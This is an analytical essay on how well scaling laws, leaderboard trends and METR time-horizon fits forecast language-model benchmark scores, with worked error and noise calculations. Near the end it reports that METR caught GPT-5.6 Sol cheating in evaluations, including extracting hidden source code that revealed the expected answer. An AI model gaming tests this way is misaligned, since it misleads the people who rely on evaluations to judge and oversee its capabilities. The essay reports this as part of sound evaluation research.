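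With logit mixing and the models up to 10²⁰ FLOP, the forecast came within 3 points of the measured 25.9%. Across nine different sets of fitted models, the average error was 3.3 points and the largest was 6.6, so the accuracy did not depend on a lucky cutoff. The choice of hint matters more, because masking alone gave forecasts well below the target's score and truncation alone gave forecasts well above it. Their average did well because the two errors offset each other. This was also a backtest on a score that was public before the study, so the researchers could see which kind of hint worked.

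On GSM8K's full test of 1,319 problems, the 95% interval around a score of 25.9% would be about ±2.4 points. Van Adrichem and colleagues used only the first 256 problems, which widens the interval to ±5.4 points. The standard law's miss of 13 points is far outside this wider interval, and the hinted law's miss of 3 points is inside it.

That interval answers a question about ability on problems of this kind, however, and the forecast was for the same 256 problems that the ladder models had answered. The largest model answered each of them 64 times. Its answer-sampling error is therefore at most

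$$\sqrt{\frac{0.259\times0.741}{256\times64}}\approx 0.0034,$$

or 0.34 points. By this measure a miss of close to 3 points is large too. The choice of problems may still have contributed to the standard law's miss, because an easy set would have raised the target's score while barely changing ladder scores near zero.

The training-run noise at 10²³ FLOP is unknown because there was only one seed at that budget. Each smaller budget had three seeds, and van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the averages. When they used only the original seed at each budget, the average forecast error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Averaging three independent runs should reduce noise by a factor of only 1.7, so either the fit must have amplified the noise or the original seeds were unlucky. The comparison gives some idea of how much seeds matter in the fitted data, but it does not show whether a second run at 10²³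 FLOP would have scored 25% or 30%.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested four families of released models on harder benchmarks. Across these four families and Delphi, hinting reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Their main comparison excluded any case in which every model already scored above zero without hints, so it tested the standard law only where that law was weakest. Of the five families, only Delphi is explicitly a ladder trained on one data recipe.

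### How often scaling is regular

A forecaster does not know in advance whether a new benchmark will behave like HellaSwag or like GSM8K. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, varied too much, or jumped suddenly.

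This seems to contradict Krajewski and colleagues, who fitted accuracy directly to compute and predicted larger models' scores with an average error of only 2.0%. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Krajewski and colleagues used models that already scored above chance and extrapolated a short way. Lourie and colleagues included tasks on which small models were still guessing, and they classed S-shaped curves as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate. The two-step method fits S-shaped curves, so it might predict scores on some of the tasks that Lourie and colleagues counted as failures.

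Lourie and colleagues classified the shapes of curves and did not predict any held-out model, so the 39% is also not a success rate for forecasts. Treating the 46 tasks as a sample of possible benchmarks gives a 95% Wilson interval of 26% to 54%. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites the result as "as little as 39%", which is fair as a warning against picking a benchmark without checking it first.

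*Small-Scale Experiments* also cites research by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models trained on the same data had the same abilities at the same loss, even if their size or architecture differed. This is encouraging for ladder forecasts, but it shows only that a curve from loss to accuracy exists. The curve may still stay flat and then rise suddenly, as it did for Delphi on GSM8K.

The curve can also change with details of the test. Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of models trained on some of the same text collections. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell with scale in the first set but followed a clean trend in the second, which was tested on questions with a different number of answer options. BoolQ showed a trend only in the first set, as the models in the second covered too narrow a range of losses. The missing trend is at least partly due to noise, since ordinary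 scatter can hide a real trend when the models are too similar.

So 39% is probably too pessimistic for a developer who has already seen a benchmark rise steadily across a ladder, though it may well be too optimistic for a benchmark on which the small models still score near chance.

### Gains that seem unrelated

Noise can also make steady progress look erratic. One argument made in 2022 was that progress on individual tasks is unpredictable, because a task's gain from a small to a medium-sized model is a poor predictor of its gain from the medium-sized to a large one. But the medium-sized model's score is added in the first gain and subtracted in the second, so noise in that score pushes the two gains in opposite directions.

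Suppose the true scores of the small, medium-sized and large models are 40%, 50% and 60%. If the medium-sized model scores 53% by luck, the measured gains are 13 and 7 points. If it scores 47%, they are 7 and 13. An error in the medium-sized model's score makes one gain larger and the other smaller by the same amount.

Let the three scores have independent noise ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃, each with variance σ², and let the true gains be the same for every task. Then the measured gains vary between tasks only through ε₂ − ε₁ and ε₃ − ε₂. Each difference has variance 2σ², and their covariance is −σ² because of the shared ε₂. The correlation is

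$$\frac{-\sigma^2}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2}\,\sqrt{2\sigma^2}} = -0.5.$$

The tasks with the largest measured gains in the first step would have the smallest in the second, even though every task was improving at the same underlying rate.

If the true gains do differ between tasks, with variance τ² in each step and correlation ρ between the steps, the measured correlation is

$$\frac{\rho\tau^2-\sigma^2}{\tau^2+2\sigma^2}.$$

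With noise of 2 points and true gains that vary by 2.8 points, a true correlation of 0.5 shows up as zero, and a perfect correlation shows up as only 0.25. A measured correlation near zero is therefore poor evidence that progress is unpredictable, unless the noise is small compared with the differences between tasks.

A researcher can avoid the artefact by training the medium-sized model twice and using a different run to calculate each gain. A negative correlation may remain, because a task that has almost reached 100% after the first step has little room to improve in the second. A sigmoid can predict this real effect.

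### Errors beside noise

The table compares the forecasts, with a dash where a figure is not available. For the two OLMo targets, each figure, including the ratio, is the median over the tasks, so the ratio is not exactly the median error divided by the median noise. If normally distributed noise in the target were the only source of error, the median ratio would be about 0.7. The two OLMo rows share most of their ladder models, so they are not independent evidence.

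| Forecast | Error | Noise | Error ÷ noise | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, part of HumanEval | – | – | – | Error as a number, any measure of noise |
| Llama 3, ARC-Challenge | Slightly too low | – | – | Error as a number, any measure of noise |
| OLMo 2 7B, ten tasks (Bhagia and colleagues) | 3.1% | 0.6% | 5.1 | The target's own noise, seed noise |
| OLMo 2 13B, 29 tasks (Heineman and colleagues) | 7.5% | 1.4% | 5.9 | Seed noise |
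| Delphi, loss | Within 0.2% | – | – | Seed noise at the target's size |
| Delphi, GSM8K, standard law (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 13 points | At most 0.34 points, from answer sampling | At least 38 | Seed noise at the target's size |
| Delphi, GSM8K, hinted law (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Under 3 points | At most 0.34 points, from answer sampling | – | Exact error, seed noise at the target's size |

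## Backtests on publicly released models

Forecasts across public models can miss because of differences in training recipe, as well as noise and the shape of the curve.

### Larger models held out

An early backtest gives some idea of how much the recipe matters. For *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected 77 pretrained models from 21 families. They fitted sigmoids to the scores of the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of the other 30. One set of curves used training compute as the predictor, and the other used a weighted sum of each model's scores on standard benchmarks such as MMLU and HumanEval. The table converts their mean squared errors on the held-out models to root-mean-square errors, in points on a rescaled accuracy from 0 to 100.

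| Task | Predicted from compute | Predicted from other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| Questions in Persian | 14.5 | 5.7 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25.1 | 11.4 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 34.6 | 9.9 |

The held-out scores have the same noise in both columns, and the curves have the same shape. But a model's benchmark scores, unlike its training compute, reflect how well its developer used that compute. Switching the predictor from compute to benchmark scores removed between 69% and 92% of the squared error, so differences in training recipe probably caused most of the misses in the compute column. Noise can account for at most the remaining 8% to 31% of the squared error.

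The second column does not show how well anyone could forecast an unreleased model, because the method needs the target model's scores on other tests. For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues lowered the compute cutoff to a quarter of its usual value after finding that many of the models used for fitting already had nearly perfect scores. The lower cutoff made prediction harder, but they chose it after seeing the results.

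They did guard against overfitting in another way, by publishing the fitted curves in May 2024 and testing them in September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They reported that the curves extrapolated accurately, although each prediction still required the new model's benchmark scores. Their results on agents are more striking but rest on very few models. The error was 1.5 points on AgentBench, where the held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2, and 6.0 points on AgentBoard, where the only held-out model was GPT-4.

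### Six routes to a record score

Pimpale and colleagues forecast the target model's general ability first, so they didn't need its own scores. In February 2025 they compared six methods on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public listing of test results. Each method uses either training compute or release date to predict the benchmark score, either directly or by first predicting Elo or the first principal component of the other benchmarks. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points.

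| Route to the score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The backtests used an expanding window with three rounds and counted only models that set a record. Some test periods lasted just two months.

The route from compute through Elo gave the worst result, missing by 19.7 points, more than either direct method. Its first step had nevertheless fitted past data very well. Among record-setting models, compute and release date each explained more than 91% of the variation in both Elo and the principal component.

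The two columns test different sets of models, so they do not cleanly compare compute with dates. A model counts as a record by date if no earlier model scored higher, and as a record by compute if no model trained with less compute scored higher. The compute figures also depend on the Chinchilla scaling law, which Pimpale and colleagues used to adjust for models trained on unusually large amounts of data.

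In a separate test, the forecaster knew a model's principal component and had to predict only the benchmark score. The error was still 6.8 points, and it was 8.0 points when the forecaster knew the model's Elo rating instead. These figures cover all the models, not only the record-setters, so they cannot be subtracted directly from the errors in the table. But they suggest that predicting a particular benchmark score from general ability is a larger source of error than predicting the timing of progress.

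It is also unclear whether the best method beats repeating the last record. Pimpale and colleagues do not report that baseline, but they list the models' scores to the nearest point, which allows a rough calculation. I split the models into groups of 10, 10, 9 and 9 and repeated the record at each cutoff. Pooling all the squared errors gives an error of 10 to 12 points, while averaging the separate benchmarks' errors and rounding gives 6 to 8. The best method's error of 8.2 points could therefore be a moderate improvement or none at all.

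### How much of the error is noise

The six benchmarks differ greatly in size, so they also differ in question-sampling noise. The table gives each benchmark's approximate number of questions and its largest possible standard error, which occurs at a score of 50%.

| Benchmark | Questions | Largest standard error, points | Range of scores among the 38 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, following instructions | 540 | 2.2 | 24% to 87% |
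| GPQA, difficult science questions | 550 | 2.1 | 23% to 38% |
| MUSR, reasoning about long stories | 760 | 1.8 | 33% to 51% |
| MATH Lvl 5, competition mathematics | 1,300 | 1.4 | 0% to 38% |
| BBH, varied reasoning tasks | 6,000 | 0.6 | 30% to 73% |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions | 12,000 | 0.5 | 11% to 56% |

Even if every benchmark were as noisy as IFEval, removing the noise would lower the best method's error only from 8.2 to 7.9 points (√(8.2² − 2.2²)). The true reduction would be smaller still, because all the models answered the same questions.

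Noise matters most on GPQA and MUSR, where the models' scores are close together. A new record on GPQA was often only a point or two above the last one, so noise could easily determine which models counted as record-setters. On MUSR, a DeepSeek model from January 2024 scored 51% and no later model exceeded 46%, so the test of record scores had no new MUSR records to use for the rest of the period.

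Some of the fitted scores contain a much larger error than sampling could produce. On MATH Lvl 5, Qwen2-72B scored 38% and its successor, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 1%, although the successor did better on four of the other five benchmarks. Gemma 2 27B also scored 1%. The scoring software most likely failed to recognise these two models' answers. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the second step to all the models, so these near-zero scores would have pulled the curve down for capable models.

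The error may also come from the curve, which runs from 0% to 100% on all six benchmarks and makes no allowance for guessing. On GPQA, a four-choice test, such a curve counts the 25% from guessing as real progress, so it gives the wrong rate of improvement once models do better than chance. The backtest cannot separate this fault from changes in recipe, but either explains an 8-point error better than the draw of questions does.

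### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then used the route from date through Elo to forecast three agent benchmarks about a year ahead. They chose it because almost every leading model has an Elo rating, although it was the second most accurate route in the backtest. They ran 17 models in a simple harness with two command shells, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. A second set of forecasts also included the best results on public leaderboards, whatever the harness.

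| Benchmark | Best fitted score, simple harness | Forecast, simple harness | Forecast, best harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 34% | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench, 40 hacking exercises | 20% | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (expert baseline = 1) | 0.51 | 0.73 | – |

For RE-Bench they relied on METR's scores for eight models and did not know the details of the harness.

The 87% forecast is the easiest to check. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 gave the state of the art as 80.9%, and the record in January cannot have been higher, so the forecast was at least 6 points too high. Identical runs of an agent on these tasks typically vary by about 1.5 points, so noise in the final score is unlikely to explain the whole error. The paper's introduction gives the same forecast as 85%, which would reduce the error to 4 points.

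Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they fitted mostly models from before the rise of reasoning models, but this forecast was too optimistic. One plausible reason is that they chose a curve that assumes agents can reach 100% on the benchmark, and OpenAI later judged about a sixth of its tasks faulty. Noise in the fitted data may also have contributed. Their 95% interval for the date when agents would reach 90% ran from October 2025 to September 2027, so a record of 80.9% in early 2026 is consistent with it.

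The choice of harness weakens any verdict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public harness known to use it. This 29-point difference is almost five times the miss. A forecast of the best score in any harness is partly a forecast of how much effort people will put into harnesses, which neither release dates nor Elo ratings measure directly. The fitted data also mixed results from both kinds of harness, so improvements in harnesses could appear in the curve as improvements in models.

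One can try to estimate the harness's effect separately from the model's. The better harness raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 1.2 in log odds, and adding 1.2 to the simple-harness forecast of 54% gives about 80%, very close to the reported record. This agreement is weak evidence for the method, because anyone who looks for a rule after seeing the result can usually find one that fits.

The 80.9% score does not test the other four forecasts. A fair check of the 54% forecast requires running the best models of January 2026 in the original simple harness. A developer's score from its own harness cannot replace that run, because the two can differ by tens of points, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results show. Checking the RE-Bench forecast likewise requires results from METR's setup.

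Another problem with the Cybench forecasts is that each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 points. If answer sampling accounts for half the variance, a single run at 66% would have a standard deviation of about 5 points on the same tasks. A score of 60% would then be compatible with both the 55% and 66% forecasts. The models used to fit the forecasts had solved at most eight tasks, so both forecasts also extrapolated a long way from a few successes.

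The backtest is a limited guide to how large the misses should have been. Its 9.5-point error for this route came from question-answering benchmarks and short test periods, while these forecasts were for agent tasks about 11 months ahead. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer periods.

### A boundary in place of a record

A record score can depend on one unusual model. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Lvl 5, while the next best models built on the same base reached 36% and 8%. Zhang, Jin and colleagues give this example in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (published in February 2026, revised in June). They did not establish the cause of the high scores, but such outliers led them to forecast a boundary that 98% of models should stay below.

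They fitted the boundary as a sigmoid of pretraining compute, with an adjustable floor and ceiling. For a model whose score is *r* points above the boundary (or below it, if *r* is negative), the penalty is

$$\rho(r)=\max(0.98\,r,\;-0.02\,r).$$

The penalty for a point above the boundary is therefore 49 times the penalty for a point below it, which pushes the curve towards the top of the data. The fit uses a slightly smoothed version of this penalty.

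For their main test, Zhang and colleagues divided thousands of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted the boundary to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next one. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Lvl 5, too many new models exceeded the boundary, especially in the earliest test. The same happened to a lesser degree on IFEval.

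These 2 points are a share of models, so they are not comparable with the 8.2 points of Pimpale and colleagues. A small error is also easy to achieve when the boundary is too high. Even if the boundary were so high that no model exceeded it, coverage would be 100% and the error only 2 points. When the boundary is too low, a 2-point error means that twice as many models as intended exceeded it.

The penalty scores are more informative because setting a boundary too high also raises the penalty. On later models, the sigmoid's average penalty was 21% lower than that of a constant boundary, which ignores compute.

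Noise in the scores has little effect on this test. Suppose models with the same compute have true scores with a standard deviation of 5 points. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 points would raise the boundary from 10.3 to 11.1 points above the average. It would also spread out the next period's scores, so the share above the boundary would hardly change. Random variation in which models people submit has somewhat more effect. In a period with 400 independent models, coverage would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

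However, the models are far from independent. The four periods contain 167, 113, 156 and 197 models built on Llama 3 8B alone, so the later models are often fine-tuned versions of old base models. This may explain part of the stability on benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, where post-training adds little to what the base model can do.

The drift in mathematics has a clearer cause. Averaged over the tasks, a more flexible curve was almost exactly as accurate on later models as the sigmoid, so the sigmoid's shape probably did not cause the drift. Pretrained models were far below the boundary on MATH Lvl 5 and IFEval, the two benchmarks with drift, but already close to it on MMLU-Pro. Better post-training could therefore raise scores on the first two without more pretraining compute. Contamination, or training on leaked problems, is another possible cause. Zhang and colleagues checked 90 leading models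 and found no clear sign that it had raised scores on AIME 2025, but they could not rule out a modest effect.

The main test covers stability over time but not extrapolation to larger models. Zhang and colleagues scored new models only within the compute range of the models used to fit the curve. Earlier, Ruan and colleagues held out larger models but did not split the data by date. Neither result shows how well a curve would predict later models that also used more compute, which are usually the models of interest.

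Over longer periods, the estimated boundary shifted even on the stable benchmarks. In a separate analysis by model size, the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Lvl 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the start and end of the data. Part of the MMLU-Pro increase may come from training models of the same size on more text, which uses more compute and would not count as drift in the main test.

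Zhang and colleagues also evaluated about 2,400 models that the leaderboard had not covered, released up to March 2026. The old boundaries still lay above the best scores on most tasks. The main exceptions were in mathematics, among high-compute models. Like the main test, this check could not detect a boundary that was too high.

### Predictions calibrated on the previous half-year

The arrival of reasoning models provides a sharper test of how a new recipe affects a prediction. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, an October 2026 study by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, covers that transition. The researchers studied benchmarks on which the best models already get every question right, and asked whether the way a model solves easy questions predicts how well it will do on harder ones.

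For each half-year from early 2024, the researchers predicted the ability of eight new models using seven or eight reference models from the half-year before. A language model judge read pairs of correct solutions and chose the one that seemed to come from the more capable model. They used comparisons between reference models to convert these choices into ability estimates. As with the second column of Ruan and colleagues, this method works only if the target model already exists.

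Their unit is squared error on an ability scale from item response theory, a method that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of models together. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where θ is the model's ability, *b* the question's difficulty, *a* how sharply the question separates models, and *c* the chance of guessing correctly. On a question with *a* = 1, no guessing and a difficulty equal to the model's ability, one extra unit of ability raises the chance of success from 50% to 73%. The size of the change depends on the question, so there is no fixed conversion to percentage points of a benchmark score.

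The table compares the judge's mean squared error with that of a baseline that assigns every new model the average ability of the reference models.

| New models | Maths, baseline | Maths, judge | Science, baseline | Science, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 0.11 |
| Late 2024 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Early 2025 | 3.41 | 3.97 | 1.16 | 0.65 |
| Late 2025 | 2.23 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
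| Early 2026 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The judge's largest error came in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared among the targets. In maths, its squared error was 0.24 for the three ordinary models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models, whose ability it underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Measurement noise cannot explain an error this large, because the 95% intervals for these models' overall maths ability were no wider than ±0.17, which corresponds to a squared error below 0.01. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge reduced the error to 3.37, though with five models this reduction could be due to chance.

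A simpler method, which predicted ability from features such as the length of the answer and of the visible reasoning, failed much more badly in the same period. Its squared error in maths was 578, a typical miss of 24 units on a scale where all the models in the study lie within about 6 units of one another. None of the reference models from late 2024 was a reasoning model, so the method probably had no basis for weighing the new models' long reasoning.

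The errors do not rise steadily from period to period. Since the references always came from the preceding half-year, the table cannot show how quickly a fixed reference set goes out of date. The judge's error did not increase measurably as new models moved further beyond the best reference model, whereas the other methods' errors did. Removing the strongest reference models harmed the judge's predictions much more than removing the weakest. A reference set that nobody updates would also lack the strongest recent models, so the judge's predictions would probably become less accurate as the set aged.

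## Forecasts of the frontier made before the result

METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, before GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 came out. Horizons measured later could not have influenced that trend, so they can be used to test it. METR did not publish predictions for individual models, so the projections below are extrapolations of its trend.

### How METR fits a time horizon

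METR's test suite consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks whose results software can check. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take. The model then attempts each task several times. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) gives the curve it fits to those attempts:

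$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}.$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. To calculate a 95% interval, METR resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refits the curve each time.

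A strong model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so small errors in that rate can change the estimated horizon a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which together imply a slope β of about 0.6. At that slope, a 10-point error in the success rate near the midpoint changes the horizon by a factor of two. The current suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and at 50% success the binomial standard error on 31 tasks is 9 points. This is only a rough guide because results on shorter tasks also constrain the curve, but it suggests that chance variation on a few dozen tasks can nearly double or halve the estimate.

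The upper end of the interval is especially uncertain because METR has no tasks long enough that Claude Opus 4.6 should almost always fail them. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, and the fitted curve still gives the model a 37% chance of success on a 30-hour task. The results therefore can't rule out a much longer horizon.

Adding long tasks can narrow the interval around a time horizon estimate. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours that mattered most in 2025. In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. For 26 of the 31 long tasks, though, METR had to estimate the length because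 it had no human completion time.

### The 2025 trend against three later models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes on the new suite, with a 95% interval of 32 to 106. If horizons double every 207 days, or about seven months, the projection for a model released *d* days later is

$$\hat h = 60 \times 2^{d/207}\ \text{minutes}.$$

The measured horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January table. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

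| Model | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Projected | Measured | 95% interval | Miss in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 164 | 104 min | 214 min | 117–480 min | 1.5–1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 150 min | 320 min | 170–729 min | 1.6–1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 3.2 h | 12.0 h | 5–66 h | 1.8–2.5 |

All three projections are below the target's interval. But that interval covers only uncertainty about the target, and the projection inherits the uncertainty in its starting value. On a logarithmic scale the two standard errors combine as usual, so the size of the miss is

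$$z=\frac{\ln(h/\hat h)}{\sqrt{SE_{start}^2+SE_{target}^2}}.$$

The last column of the table gives two values of *z* because the intervals are lopsided. The smaller uses each interval's full width. The larger uses only the facing halves, the upper half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the lower half for the target.

By either version, the misses for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are below the usual threshold of 1.96, even though the models' measured horizons were about twice the projections. For Claude Opus 4.6, one value is above the threshold and the other is below it. The larger value is probably the better guide, because the smaller one uses the full width, which includes the long upper tail, and that tail has little bearing on whether the true horizon could be as low as 3.2 hours. All the models also attempted largely the same tasks, so part of the error from the choice of tasks would cancel. Both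 points suggest that the miss for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than noise, but not by a wide margin.

All three projections start from the same measurement, so three misses in the same direction are weaker evidence than three independent misses would be. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 106 minutes, the top of its interval, the projections become 184 minutes, 264 minutes and 5.6 hours, and each falls inside its target model's interval. Uncertainty about the doubling time matters less over such a short period. METR's 95% interval for its long-run doubling time on the old suite is 162 to 223 days, and even a 162-day doubling time would give a projection of only 4.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

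A faster forecast was also available in March 2025. According to *METR Time Horizons*, another LessWrong post, the original METR report noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, though only six data points supported this. A four-month doubling time gives 152 minutes for GPT-5, 283 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.1 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, each within that model's interval. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) put growth in the nine months after the paper at about sixfold, compared with the 2.4-fold growth that a seven-month doubling time would have produced. The recent trend forecast these models better than the long-term one, although a forecaster in early 2025 had good reason to distrust a trend based on six points.

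Growth also did not level off, although the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted suggested it might. That curve would have flattened out at roughly 200 minutes, twice the leading models' horizon at the curve's midpoint.

### The same forecast on the old suite

A forecaster in March 2025 would have had to use METR's old suite, because the suite that gives the 60-minute starting point was released ten months later. On the old suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes, which leads to projections of 97 minutes for GPT-5 and 140 for Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured 138 minutes for GPT-5 (interval 68 to 281) and 289 for Claude Opus 4.5 (interval 110 to 1,268). Both projections were again too low, but they fall inside these wider intervals, so anyone who checked the forecast in December 2025 would have had no reason to call it wrong.

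The new suite raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Changes like these shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different quantities.

METR also moved its tests to another harness. On the old tasks, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes in the old harness to 164 in the new one, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 289 to 270. These differences include chance variation between runs, and METR considers the harness a minor cause of the overall changes.

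### The March correction and the choice of curve

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the January estimates. The fitting procedure included a penalty on β², which made every curve shallower than the data justified. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve reaches 50% near or beyond the length of the longest tasks in the suite, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

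If the correction took the full 20% off both the estimates and their intervals, GPT-5's interval would become 94 to 384 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's would become 136 to 583 minutes. The projections of 104 and 150 minutes would then fall inside their respective intervals. The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

METR also found that other defensible choices would lower the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column in the table shows each result divided by the projected 3.2 hours. These ratios don't account for changes to the starting value, which should be smaller because METR found that most of these choices affected the estimates for earlier models less.

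| How METR calculates the horizon | Claude Opus 4.6 | Measured ÷ projected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 12.0 h | 3.8 |
| Counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h | 2.8 |
| Same slope β for every model | about 8.4 h | 2.6 |
| Adjusting for noise in task lengths | 7.6 h | 2.4 |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 h | 2.3 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise in task lengths | 5.3 h | 1.7 |

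In the second row, giving the model extra successes surprisingly shortens its horizon, because it removes failures on very short tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on those tasks, so even a few failures make the best-fitting curve much shallower. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The version with one slope for all models did best when METR predicted results on task families it had held out, which is some reason to prefer that version's estimate of 8.4 hours.

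The private-task estimate shows how much a few tasks can matter. It leaves out the 34 tasks that METR has published, which reduces Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. The public tasks include all five from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at one RE-Bench task that Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed, and it improved greatly on three others. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at optimisation problems.

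Noise in the task lengths is harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded lengths are therefore likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of models that solve those tasks. To estimate the effect, METR simulated extra noise and extrapolated back to no noise. It calls the result very uncertain and can't rule out a reduction in horizons of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

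All of these estimates are above the projection, and none is below the lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. The seven-month trend was therefore probably too slow, but the error could be anywhere from less than a factor of two to nearly a factor of four.

### Three horizons for one model

For GPT-5.6 Sol, a decision about scoring mattered more than any of these choices. METR (2026) evaluated the model in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested in its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

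Extending the trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the date of METR's evaluation gives 5.1 hours with a seven-month doubling time and 16 hours with a four-month one.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Horizon | 95% interval | Seven-month projection | Four-month projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 h | 5–40 h | Barely inside | Inside |
| Discard | 71 h | 13–11,400 h | Too low | Inside |
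| Count as successes | Over 270 h | – | Far too low | Far too low |

The choice of scoring rule changes the result by a factor of more than 20, while the two projections differ by a factor of about three. Discarding the attempts also leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. A forecast of this model's horizon would have needed to state the scoring rule in advance, and METR's usual rule would have been the natural choice.

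METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art. That is a reasonable way to assess a model, but the judgement can't be used to test the trend because it is partly based on it.

The suite is becoming less useful for testing forecasts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 2025 paper predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. A working month is about 167 hours, ten times the limit, so METR could not use this suite to check the prediction even if it came true early.

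METR released a new version of its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. Models also designed evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Forecasters who fitted a curve to the earlier suite will have to refit it before comparing it with the new results.

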